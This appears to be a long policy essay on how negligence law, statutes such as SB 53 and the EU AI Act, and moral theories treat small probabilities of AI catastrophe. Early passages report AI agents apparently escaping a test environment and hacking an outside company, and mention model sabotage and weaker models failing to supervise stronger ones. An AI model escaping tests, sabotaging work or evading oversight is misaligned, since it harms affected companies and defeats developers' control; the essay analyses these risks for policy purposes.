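In negligence law, a developer could ignore the risk, however small the burden of precautions, only if a reasonable developer would dismiss it as far-fetched. The leading companies would find that hard to argue, because they have studied the risk and written about it. In 2025 Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. The company judged the risk "very low, but not completely negligible". An Australian court deciding whether the risk was "not insignificant" could treat that judgment as a clear admission. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out safeguards against "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

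According to the Los Angeles Times, about 700 AI agents inside OpenAI hacked into another company in the summer of 2026 to solve a problem. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* adds that they had broken out of their testing environment. Any developer can now foresee agents leaving a test and attacking an outside company's systems again. Before this, a developer might have argued that nobody had seen it happen.

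Foreseeing extinction is different from foreseeing another break-in, though. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, explains that an AI system would struggle to produce a deadly virus because every step needs the right sequence, temperature and order, and a single mistake ruins the whole process. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, objects that the predictions of doom are unscientific because they cannot be disproved.

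Xing's point is a good reason to lower the probability, but a very unlikely harm need not be far-fetched, as the Privy Council held about the oil fire in Sydney Harbour. Khlaaf's objection is stronger on whether a harm is far-fetched, because a court would want evidence of how it could happen. An agent escaping from a test, or a model helping a novice with a pathogen, would be some evidence. A court might reasonably find deaths from a cyberattack foreseeable and still hear experts disagree about whether extinction is.

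### What the statutes require

Legislators have not waited for courts to decide this. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident has to be of a certain kind:

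- the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- it carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- it evades the control of its developer or user

SB 53 sets no numerical probability threshold for catastrophic risk. Its term "foreseeable" is close to the common-law test, and "material" implies some minimum that the Act never quantifies. The Act requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing these risks, but it does not make any level of catastrophic risk unlawful. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. A large developer that breaks the rules can face a penalty of up to $1 million per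 violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek.

Lawmakers in California and New York had considered imposing a duty of care on developers. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to take reasonable care against unreasonable risks of mass casualties. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a frontier model that created an "unreasonable risk" of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The legislature removed that ban after negotiations with the governor and brought the Act close to SB 53, though it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the "unreasonable risk" standard, courts would have weighed a model's dangers against its benefits and the cost of precautions, as they do in negligence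 cases, whereas the final laws mostly require developers to disclose what they are doing.

The European Union's AI Act goes further. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which leaves no obvious room for ignoring a severe harm just because it is unlikely. If training a general-purpose model used more than 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that the model has "high-impact capabilities" and so counts as a model with systemic risk. The provider of such a model must test it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

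In 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that shows providers how to comply. Signatories must consider four systemic risks in particular: weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must decide in advance what level of each risk is acceptable, and go ahead with a model only if its risks are within those levels. But the code lets companies set the levels themselves and describe them in terms of what a model can do, without giving a probability. A company that set a high level of acceptable risk could therefore comply while running a risk that most people would refuse.

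### The United Kingdom's statement on liability

The United Kingdom has no comparable statute, so English courts would apply ordinary contract and negligence law. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts chaired by a senior judge, published its view of how that law applies to AI harms (Freshfields, *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms*, 2026). Its statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues, covers harm that nobody caused deliberately. The statement does not bind judges, but Mishcon de Reya expects them to find it persuasive (*AI and liability*, 2026). The taskforce sees "no conceptual reason" why negligence cannot apply to AI failures.

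A developer's duty of care depends on its place in the supply chain. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* uses the example of a tool that helps radiologists read scans. Its developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would struggle to notice. The developer of the underlying general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses, because such a model has so many possible uses.

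That reasoning applies better to a misread scan than to a catastrophe. A general-purpose developer may not foresee that somebody will use its model in a hospital, but it will foresee attempts to make biological weapons if it tests for them. It shouldn't be able to escape the duty by not testing, since the law also covers what it should have known. Under a threshold, the homeowner had a similar reason not to look at her bracket. The taskforce accepts that a developer might be liable for creating a "source of danger" if it releases a system without suitable safeguards, knowing what harm people could do with it. It thinks such cases will be rare, and that the more general the system, the more extreme the facts would have to be to establish liability.

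By contrast, Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. If an agent attacks a company on its own initiative, there is no careless user to share the blame. English law also can't treat the agent as an employee whose employer is liable for its wrongs, because an AI system is not a legal person and so can't commit a wrong.

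The taskforce also answers developers who say their rivals would have caused the same harm anyway. Normally a claimant must show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's breach. But when several parties each breached a duty and contributed to the same harm, and no single contribution was necessary or sufficient, it may be enough to show that the defendant materially contributed to it. The taskforce sees no reason in principle why courts could not apply this rule to AI.

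If a duty exists, a court still has to decide how careful the developer should have been, and it will look at industry practice. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand warned against relying too much on that practice. Two tugs had lost their barges in a storm off New Jersey because they had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Hand held the owners liable because a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting a cheap and useful device. Similarly, testing AI agents in environments they can escape from isn't necessarily reasonable, even if all the leading developers do it.

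### When nobody can sue or pay

Negligence law encourages care partly through the threat of damages, but that threat weakens once the harm exceeds what a developer can pay. Suppose a developer has $500 billion and runs a 1% risk of a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion, but the developer can pay at most $500 billion, so its expected liability is only $5 billion. A company that considered only lawsuits would refuse to spend $6 billion to remove the risk, although the Hand formula would require it to spend up to $100 billion. At $13.7 million per death, the developer's entire wealth would cover about 36,500 deaths, and it would pay nothing more for any further deaths. Lawyers and economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

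If everybody dies, nobody can sue, so a developer's expected damages for extinction are zero whatever its probability. Liability therefore gives the developer the same incentive as a de minimis threshold that no extinction risk could exceed. Insurance can't fix this, since no insurer would be left to pay.

Ordinary negligence has another weakness, even when the harm is small enough for the developer to compensate, because the claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. When nobody knows how to make a very capable system reliably safe, a developer may take every known precaution, still leave a substantial risk, and owe nothing if the harm occurs. Courts also tend to consider how carefully someone did something, and seldom whether they should have done it at all.

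Strict liability would make developers pay for the harm their systems cause, however careful they had been. American law already imposes it for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, the summary of American law whose draft Stapleton examined, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it isn't in common usage and creates a "foreseeable and highly significant" risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. Only a few companies train frontier models, which suggests the activity isn't in common usage, but they would surely dispute that its risk is "highly significant".

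The legal scholar Gabriel Weil, in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk, argues for strict liability and adds a remedy for disasters too large to compensate. A court would award punitive damages in smaller cases that came close to something much worse. Suppose a type of failure has a 1% chance of causing a loss of $1 million and a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster costing $10 trillion. The second risk has an expected cost of

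1/1,000,000 × $10 trillion = $10 million.

For the developer to face that cost in advance, a court hearing the small case must add

$10 million / 0.01 = $1 billion

in punitive damages. Under this rule a one-in-a-million risk counts in full, and the developer has to take it into account before anything terrible happens.

The proposal would require large changes in the law. American courts usually reserve punitive damages for reckless or malicious conduct, and the Supreme Court said in 2003 that awards more than nine times the compensation would rarely be constitutional. In the example, the ratio is a thousand to one. A jury would also have to estimate the one-in-a-million probability, and halving or doubling it would change the award by half a billion dollars or more. Finally, the method works only if minor failures tend to come before major ones, because a system that behaved well until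 it could no longer be stopped would produce no small cases to punish.

Strict liability could also discourage some projects that are worthwhile overall, because developers would be liable for all the harm their systems cause but collect only part of the benefit. This concern is reasonable for a medical tool that occasionally fails, but weaker when the system could harm everyone who would have benefited from it.

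### Limits in the style of nuclear safety

Nuclear power already faces a version of the judgment-proof problem. American law caps the industry's liability for a single accident at roughly $16 billion, and the government relies mainly on licensing to keep reactors safe. Several AI researchers, including Stuart Russell, want governments to regulate AI similarly, by requiring companies to show that a system is safe enough before using it.

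The panel's estimates can be compared with existing limits for other hazards by assuming that a catastrophe kills exactly 10% of people, the minimum that would count as one, and that the risk is spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100.

| Estimate or limit | Yearly risk of death to one person |
|---|---|
| US safety goal for reactor accidents, for people nearby | 1 in 2,000,000 |
| HSE's "broadly acceptable" line | 1 in 1,000,000 |
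| Median expert, slow AI progress (2% by 2100) | 1 in 37,000 |
| HSE's intolerable line for the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Median expert, rapid AI progress (10% by 2100) | 1 in 7,400 |

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert's estimate implies a risk that HSE would call intolerable from a chemical plant. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in a decade implies an average of at least one in 100 a year, which is a hundred times HSE's threshold for intolerable risk.

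Even so, an individual-risk limit set for reactors would be too lax for extinction, for the same reason that HSE's lower line was too lax for a machine that might destroy the Earth. To keep expected deaths below one a year, the annual limit on the probability of extinction would have to be about one in 8 billion.

The physicist Max Tegmark has proposed that AI companies calculate the probability of losing control of a superintelligent system before they build it. He calls this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton and his limit on the chance of igniting the atmosphere. Tegmark thinks that if several companies calculated it and agreed, governments would have the political will to act together. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three co-authors tried to estimate part of this probability by having weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in games. They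 rated the players on the Elo scale from chess, on which a player rated 400 points higher should win about ten games in eleven. With the best arrangement of intermediate supervisors they found, the supervisors succeeded against an opponent 400 points stronger 52% of the time in a debating game and less than 14% of the time in the three other games, one of which involved finding hidden flaws in computer code.

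These experiments are relevant because companies hope to use weaker systems to check stronger ones. However, they measure how often a supervisor loses a game, which is not the same as a Compton constant, the probability of losing control of the Earth. A company can also combine supervision with other safeguards or decline to use the system. Tegmark's own estimate of about 90% depends on how far results like these apply to real systems.

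### Growiec and Prettner's tolerable risk

Growiec and Prettner, who are economists, ask a different question: how much extinction risk would be worth accepting for what AI could bring? They imagine a benevolent planner who chooses between two futures. Without an AI takeover, consumption grows at 1.75% a year with no risk from AI. With one, AI systems make the major decisions and consumption grows at 30% a year, but there is a probability *p* that the AI has the wrong goals and everyone dies immediately. If *W*₀ is the total value of the first future, *W*₁ the value of the second when it goes well, and extinction is worth zero, the planner accepts any risk up to the point where

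(1 − *p*) × *W*₁ = *W*₀, or *p* = 1 − *W*₀ / *W*₁.

The result depends mostly on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which a coefficient of risk aversion, θ, describes. A year at consumption *C*, measured in multiples of the minimum that people need to survive, is worth

(*C*^(1 − θ) − 1) / (1 − θ).

This value has no upper limit if θ is one or less, and it cannot exceed 1 / (θ − 1) if θ is greater than one. The table gives the highest risk the planner would accept when future value is discounted by 3% a year.

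| Risk aversion (θ) | Ceiling on the value of a year | Highest tolerable risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | None | Anything short of certainty |
| 1 | None | 45% |
| 1.5 | 2 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most estimates of how people behave, and so arrive at 0.28%. (One passage of their article prints 0.0028%, but their table and discussion give 0.28%.) That is below the median researcher's estimate of 5% in 2023 and slightly below the superforecasters' 0.38%.

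The low figure depends on a surprising assumption, implied by the results, that consumption today is about 47,000 times the survival minimum. A year of life then scores 1.99 out of a possible 2, so unlimited wealth could add only half a per cent, which isn't worth much risk. If today's consumption were 100 times the minimum, a year would score 1.8, and the same formula would allow a risk of about 6%. The planner's caution therefore depends as much on where the survival minimum is set as on attitudes to risk.

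The planner's choice also depends on the discount rate. With θ at 1.5, the planner would accept certain extinction as long as it came at least 196 years after the takeover, because discounting at 3% a year leaves everything after that with only 0.28% of the total weight. Someone who thought the lives of people in 2250 mattered as much as ours would not accept this, whatever the growth rate.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, even with θ at one, the planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. At 30% growth, people would still be as rich as they were at the takeover within seven years. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that θ governs both how people spread spending over time and how they feel about extinction, and that the two attitudes could well differ.

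### If nobody can measure the probability

A limit on the probability of catastrophe is useful only if somebody can tell whether a system meets it. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, considers 10% a not unreasonable estimate of the chance of human extinction within a decade. But he also says, in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), that "nobody knows how to estimate it". Growiec and Prettner describe their breakdown of the probability as rough guesses, since there are no past cases to learn from. A company that reported a tiny figure would face the flawed-calculation problem, because the chance of a mistake in its argument would probably be larger than the figure.

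In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argue that companies should set limits on risk, because these limits directly address what people care about. For now, though, they recommend that companies use those limits mainly to choose capability thresholds, which are easier to check, and base their decisions on the capability thresholds. For example, a company might decide that a model needs stronger safeguards if it can guide a novice through making a pathogen. Testers can at least investigate whether a model has that ability.

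The risk of a catastrophe is hard to measure, which is a good objection to a precise legal limit but doesn't justify ignoring the risk. A developer who can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe also can't show that it is below one in a million. If the law placed the burden of proof on developers, as nuclear licensing does on applicants, no one could yet show that they met a limit of one in 8 billion, so the limit would in effect ban the most capable systems. People who would welcome that result should argue for it explicitly as a ban.

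Regulators could also cap the rates of events that developers can count, such as how often AI agents try to leave a test environment and how often they succeed. They could set these caps before anyone agrees on the probability of extinction. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of a meltdown by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and power supplies, many of which they have observed. The same method wouldn't give a trustworthy estimate for AI, because nobody has a complete list of the ways an AI system could cause a catastrophe.

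## Whether a small reduction in AI catastrophe risk is too small to matter

Most people will never build an advanced AI system, but some of them could slightly lower the chance that one causes a catastrophe. A student could become a safety researcher, a donor could pay her salary, and a legislator could vote for stricter testing. None of them created the danger. The chance of a catastrophe may be several per cent, but any one of them would almost certainly reduce it by much less than that.

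It is easy to confuse the two figures. In *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026) imagines that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven on heads or hell on tails. A stranger in an alley says he can make the coin land heads if you give him your wallet. You object that this sounds like Pascal's mugging, and he answers that it can't be, because the chance of hell is 50%. That is no reason to hand over the wallet. The simple probability of hell is one half, but the incremental probability, the difference your wallet makes, is close to zero. Thornley concludes that nobody can show that working on AI safety is worthwhile just by showing that AI is very dangerous. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.)

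Some readers replied that this argument is usually about governments. A government could plausibly remove a large part of a large risk, so it mostly needs to know whether the total risk is high. One person also needs to know how much influence they have. Thornley thinks his readers have enough, because they are at most about four acquaintances away from presidents and the heads of AI companies. But millions of other people are about as close. If a law would lower the risk by one percentage point, and a campaigner raises the chance that it passes by one in 10,000, she lowers the risk by one in a million.

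A small reduction in the risk of an AI catastrophe can still be worth making. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the example of airline pilots, who rehearse emergencies they will probably never face. An engine failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million, so a pilot who skipped the rehearsal would probably never crash as a result. Most people still admire the pilot who rehearses. The comparison with AI is imperfect, though, because rehearsing takes little effort and airlines can estimate the risk from past crashes.

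### What one career might change

Some calculations from 2023 used a unit called the microdoom, a one-in-a-million drop in the probability of an existential catastrophe. They assumed that 350 people were working on AI safety and that the existential risk from AI was above 20%. They combined these figures with a guess about how much of that risk a larger workforce would remove to estimate one person's share of the reduction.

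Two more estimates appeared in 2026. The anonymous *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* has a middle case and a deliberately low one. Hazem (2026) wrote *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* as a first-year university student choosing a career. He assumed that each doubling of the total safety research ever done removes 5% of the remaining risk, and that only 30% of his work would be work nobody else would have done. Both estimates are in years of life or dollars, so the table converts them back into probabilities.

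| Estimate | Main assumptions | Drop in risk from one career |
|---|---|---|
| 2023, shrinking returns | 100,000 researchers would lower the risk by 20 percentage points, and each one adds less than the last | 49 in a million |
| 2023, equal returns | Going from 350 to 10,000 researchers would lower the risk by 10 points | 10 in a million |
| 2023, unequal researchers | The existing 350 lower the risk by 10 points, and a tenth of them do 90% of this | 31 in a million for the median researcher |
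| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, middle case | 2,500 researchers have a 50% chance of lowering the risk by 5 points | 10 in a million |
| *Estimates of the expected utility gain*, low case | 10,000 researchers have a 1% chance of lowering the risk by 1 point | 0.01 in a million |
| Hazem, as published | The total risk is 0.75% | About 0.02 in a million |
| Hazem, with a corrected total risk | The total risk is 25% | About 0.6 in a million |

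The highest figure is almost 5,000 times the lowest, and nobody has good evidence for any of them. Each depends on a guess about how much a whole field of research will achieve. Hazem writes that nobody has measured the effect of doubling the research, and that he took his 5% from the low end of a range somebody suggested in an online comment. He also mistakenly attributed his total risk of 0.75% to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters, until a member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%. Correcting this number makes the estimated effect of a career about 33 times as large, raising it from roughly one in 50 million to one in 1.6 million. Hazem now endorses his post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

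Dividing a field's total achievement by its number of researchers also overstates what one more would add. A commenter on *Expected impact of a career in AI safety*, a 2022 estimate by Jordan Taylor, argued that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have. The field has also grown, to about 1,100 people by Hazem's count, which lowers the result of the 2023 formula for diminishing returns from 49 in a million to 16.

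Better methods are hard to find. Sempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, reviews several ways of estimating a project's effect on existential risk and lists randomised trials as impossible. Claire Zabel, commenting on *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, which asks why AI safety has no equivalent of the charity evaluator GiveWell, says the field changes so fast that any estimate soon loses its value. Preventing accidents also differs from preventing extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, decline to estimate the probability of extinction and warn that evidence for one step towards it does not establish the later steps. Research that makes AI-driven cyberattacks rarer may therefore do very little to prevent extinction.

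A researcher might even increase the danger. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn that AI could kill everyone, commented on Hazem's post that the hard part is making sure the effect is positive. He thinks useless work distracts other people, and work that exaggerates its own success encourages false hope. Another commenter, Michael Dickens, believes that much past safety research did harm by making AI easier to sell, which sped up its development.

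Doubt about whether a project would lower or raise the risk quickly shrinks the estimate of how much it helps. Suppose a project has a 50.5% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49.5% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is only one in 100 million. Tarsney mentions an extreme version of this doubt, in which history is so sensitive to small changes that every choice has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one.

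### One in a million, test by test

Suppose AI has a 5% chance of killing everyone, and a research grant would lower that chance by one in a million, to 4.9999%. With 8.2 billion people alive, the grant would save 8,200 expected lives, but each person's risk of death would fall by only one in a million. A grant with a hundredth of the effect would save 82 expected lives and lower each person's risk by one in 100 million. The table shows the result of each test, valuing an expected life at $13.7 million and assuming that a rescuer must give up at most $10,000 for one certain rescue.

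| Test | Risk falls by 1 in a million | Risk falls by 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeability in negligence law | Passes if extinction is not far-fetched | Passes on the same condition |
| Hand formula | Compulsory up to $112 billion | Compulsory up to $1.1 billion |
| Hand formula, with the loss capped at a year of world output | Compulsory up to $110 million | Compulsory up to $1.1 million |
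| One-in-a-million line, applied to the total risk | Far above the line | Far above the line |
| One-in-a-million line, applied to the reduction | On the line | Below the line: ignore |
| Scaling view, one victim at a time | A rescuer owes 1 cent | A rescuer owes 0.01 cents |
| Scaling view, adding up victims | $82 million, or the limit on total sacrifice | $820,000, or the limit on total sacrifice |
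| Ex ante contractualism, one person pays | At most $27 | At most 27 cents |
| Ex ante contractualism, everyone alive pays | Up to $13.70 each | Up to 14 cents each |
| Discounting below 1 in 10,000, applied to one grant | Ignore | Ignore |
| Discounting below 1 in 10,000, applied to a joint effort that removes one percentage point | Counts | Counts |

The legal tests apply to a developer that could take the same precaution, but not to an outside donor or student, who owes nobody a duty of care. A court would probably ask whether the harm was foreseeable. The harm is the same in both columns, so the size of the reduction matters only when the court weighs the precaution's benefit against its burden. A developer who persuaded the court that extinction was far-fetched would not be liable for omitting either precaution, or even one that removed the whole 5% risk.

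Kosonen supposes, conservatively in her view, that AI has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction in the next hundred years and that $1 billion spent on safety would remove a hundredth of that risk. This would lower the probability of extinction by one in 100,000. At that rate, a one-in-a-million reduction costs $100 million and a one-in-100-million reduction costs $1 million. The Hand formula requires both, because the expected loss each prevents is more than a thousand times its cost. If the loss is capped at a year of world output, the expected loss prevented still exceeds the cost, but only slightly.

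The EPA's line for air pollutants applies to the risk that a source creates, so a regulator who treated AI as a source would compare the line with the whole 5%, which is 50,000 times higher. Applying the line to the grant's reduction in risk would be an easy mistake, because that reduction is exactly one in a million for each person, the same as the line. Like Parfit's engineers, a regulator who ignored every reduction below the line could skip slightly more than 50,000 precautions that would together remove the entire risk.

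On the scaling view, how much a rescuer owes depends greatly on whether we add up the people at risk. She owes one cent for the sake of any one stranger. Her own safety gives her a much stronger reason to act, since by the official value she should be willing to pay $13.70 to reduce her own risk. If she must add up all 8.2 billion people, she owes as much as $82 million. Everyone alive could raise the same total by giving one cent each, which would ask far less of any one person.

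Hardly anybody has $82 million, and a moral theory could cap the total anyone has to give up at $10,000. On Kosonen's assumptions, $10,000 lowers the probability of extinction by one in 10 billion, which saves 0.82 expected lives. The scaling view requires a donor to give at most $8,200 for that reduction, so she can keep her money. If money works slightly better than Kosonen assumed, she has to give the $10,000. Estimates of what safety work achieves are much too rough to settle whether she has to give.

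Under ex ante contractualism, if a single donor pays for the grant, each other person can complain only about a one-in-a-million risk, valued at $13.70. The donor's own benefit is worth the same, so the others can ask her to give at most about $27. On this view, a student therefore does nothing wrong if she turns down a safety job that pays $50,000 a year less than her alternative, even if taking it would save 8,200 expected lives. Frick's separate concern for people's total well-being might still count against her choice. Scanlon's focus on principles doesn't change the result, because extinction is a single danger.

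The conclusion changes when many people share the cost. If the United States paid $100 million for the grant, each resident would contribute about 29 cents and gain a reduction in risk worth $13.70. The smaller grant would cost each resident about a third of a cent and give each a risk reduction worth 14 cents. Nobody has a reasonable complaint against either tax, so contractualists who excuse the student can still hold that the government must act.

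### Discounting one grant or everybody's

A person who ignores probabilities below Buffon's threshold of one in 10,000 would ignore both grants and every career in the table of estimates if she applied the threshold to the difference each one makes. Monton's threshold of one in 2 quadrillion would exclude none of them. Kosonen takes discounting small probabilities seriously but argues that it does not undermine concern for the far future, and she responds to three arguments to the contrary.

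One argument is that extinction itself is too improbable to count. Most estimates of AI risk are well above the thresholds that discounters have proposed, so this argument fails for anyone who accepts those estimates. It may also fail under the tail rule, because extinction may not be among the very worst results. Kosonen thinks there is a non-negligible chance of a future with so much human and animal suffering that it would be worse than no future. If that chance is above one in 10,000, the tail rule with Buffon's threshold ignores only part of it and still counts extinction, however improbable extinction is.

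Another argument is that the far future seems to matter only because of tiny chances that it will be enormous. Kosonen replies by comparing a $10,000 gift to the Against Malaria Foundation, which would save about 2.5 lives, with the same gift to AI safety. She assumes that the population reaches 11 billion and stays there, and that people live for 80 years. The gift to AI safety would then save more lives if humanity lasted just 265 more years. She thinks humanity is likely to last that long even if the chance of extinction in the next century is one in six, so the result doesn't depend on settling other planets or creating digital minds.

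The most relevant argument is that any single gift has only a negligible chance of making a difference. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many possible defences, each cheap and very unlikely to work. If each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid, launching five million of them has about a 99.3% chance of success. Anyone who dismisses each launch separately as too unlikely to work would launch none. Kosonen suggests that people should instead ask whether their joint effort has a non-negligible chance of succeeding. By that standard, if 10,000 grants each lower the risk from AI by one in a million, together they lower it by one percentage point, and every donor should count her share.

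A donor who cares only about results can object that the effect of the joint effort is irrelevant to her decision, because she can choose only whether she herself gives. Other people give the same amount either way, so her choice makes a one-in-a-million difference at most, which is below her threshold.

Kosonen considers two ways around the objection. Rule utilitarians think people should follow the rules that would have the best results if everyone followed them, and if everyone ignored small contributions, the asteroid would hit. Evidential decision theorists treat a person's choice as evidence about what similar people will choose, so a donor who gives should become more confident that others are giving too. Either idea may be right, but both have implications well beyond probability discounting. The evidential answer also depends on how closely other people's decisions correlate with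 the donor's, and for most donors the correlation is probably weak.

Whether the joint effort lowers the risk also depends on who is counted as part of it. Safety researchers and their funders together probably lower the risk, but everyone whose work affects AI may well raise it, because that group includes the companies building the systems. Lundgren and Stefánsson raise a similar problem when they ask whether to count people by town or by country.

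The expected value of the grants doesn't depend on whether anyone thinks of them as a group. Each of the 10,000 grants counts for 8,200 expected lives, and together they count for 82 million. A commenter on Thornley's post makes a similar point about the stranger in the alley. If a vast number of people could each hand over a wallet, and the wallets together were sure to change where everyone ends up, it would be absurd for all of them to refuse because each wallet did so little. This is a good reply to the worry that every tiny contribution is a mugging, but it doesn't help a mugger who is making things up, because even a vast number of wallets would then change nothing.

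### Adding future lives

The 8,200 lives include only people who have already been born. Counting future people gives enormous totals. Tarsney quotes an estimate by Bostrom that a civilisation spread among the stars could support the equivalent of at least 10⁵² human lives. If that figure has a 1% chance of being right, lowering the probability of extinction by one in 10²⁰ would still save 10³⁰ expected lives. With totals this large, almost any chance of preventing extinction outweighs everything else a person could do.

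The philosopher David Thorstad argues that the usual sums are much too high if the danger is as severe and lasting as many of the people who use them believe. Preventing extinction this century gives humanity a long future only if it also survives the later centuries. Suppose the risk of extinction is *r* in every century, and each century that humanity survives has the value *v*. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/*r* centuries, so lowering this century's risk by an amount Δ is worth about

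Δ × *v* / *r*.

The table applies this to the one-in-a-million grant, using the current 132 million births a year, or about 13 billion a century.

| Risk of extinction in every century | Expected length of the future | Future lives that the grant saves |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 centuries | About 66,000 |
| 1% | 100 centuries | About 1.3 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 centuries | About 13 million |

Harris's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper reports Thorstad's surprising conclusion that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when the risk is lower. A project that lowers the century's risk *r* by Δ is worth Δ × *v* / *r*, where *v* is the value of one century, so the same Δ is worth more when *r* is lower. If the project instead removes a fixed fraction *f* of the risk, Δ is *f* × *r* and the project is worth *f* × *v*. Removing a tenth of the risk is then worth a tenth of one century, whether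 *r* is 1% or 50%. Thorstad still thinks that reducing the risk is important, but not overwhelmingly more important than tackling poverty or disease.

People who expect a huge future usually reply that the risk will not stay high. If it is 20% this century and falls to 0.1% once humanity has learned to control AI, the grant again saves about 13 million future lives. This reply is coherent, but they need evidence that the risk will fall, and so far they have mostly offered hope. Hazem avoids the problem by assuming that other dangers will keep posing a 2% risk to humanity per generation and that only half of AI catastrophes would be permanent. He estimates that about 90 billion people are at stake, roughly 11 times as many as are alive now.

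Thorstad's criticism does not affect the 8,200 present lives, which would be worth $112 billion at the official value even if no one were born after this century.

### Present lives alone

Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that governments should rely on standard cost-benefit analysis, which they think supports preventing catastrophes without any appeal to longtermism. Longtermists give great weight to the interests of future generations, and often argue for preventing catastrophes by pointing to how many people could live in the future. Shulman and Thornley object that this argument would also require the present generation to make extreme sacrifices for small reductions in risk, a policy no democratic government could adopt.

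Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated that spending $250 billion on stronger healthcare systems would lower the chance of extinction in the next hundred years by about one in 2.2 million. If only people now alive count, that saves about 3,700 expected lives at $67 million each, nearly five times the official value of a life. If the future contains 1,000 centuries at today's birth rate and those lives count too, it saves about six million expected lives at roughly $42,000 each. A government that counted future lives in full would have to spend the money on extinction grounds alone, while one that counted only present lives would need another reason, such as preventing ordinary pandemics.

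Counting only people alive now also gives a clear answer when the probability really is minute. Newberry estimated in 2021 that spending $1.2 billion to find all the remaining asteroids wider than 10 kilometres would lower the chance of extinction within a century by one in 300 billion. Among people alive now, that would save about one thirty-seventh of a life in expectation. Officials could reject the project because it costs too much for so small an expected benefit, without any rule about small probabilities.

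The same arithmetic makes a much stronger case for reducing AI risk. Even if the American government ignored foreigners and future generations, it would value the one-in-a-million reduction at $4.7 billion, so it should buy it for $100 million. It should also pay $1 million for the smaller reduction, which is worth $47 million to its citizens. Both purchases would still be worthwhile if they cost ten times as much as estimated.

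The economist Charles Jones reaches a similar view by starting from the total risk. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values a life at $10 million, which makes avoiding a 1% risk of death worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year of American output per head. If the danger falls within the next twenty years, avoiding it could justify spending 5% of national output annually, depending on how much the spending reduces the risk. Most versions of his model justify spending at least 1% a year without counting future generations. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that people don't need to think the probability is 90% before they act, because even 1% justifies large measures.

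Jones's conclusion depends heavily on the spending being effective. One per cent of American output is about $300 billion. If each life is valued at $13.7 million, a year's spending at that level is worth the money to the present American population only if it lowers the probability of extinction by at least about 64 in a million. If the total risk is 5%, that is a cut of about one part in 800. This seems achievable for $300 billion, but nobody has shown that it is, and the money could do harm if companies used it to build more capable systems faster.

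A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (factors of ten) objects to Jones's figures on different grounds, arguing that money for AI safety would save far more people, and with much more certainty, if it went to global health. Charities that GiveWell recommends save lives in poor countries for about $5,000 each, while Jones values a life at $10 million, 2,000 times as much.

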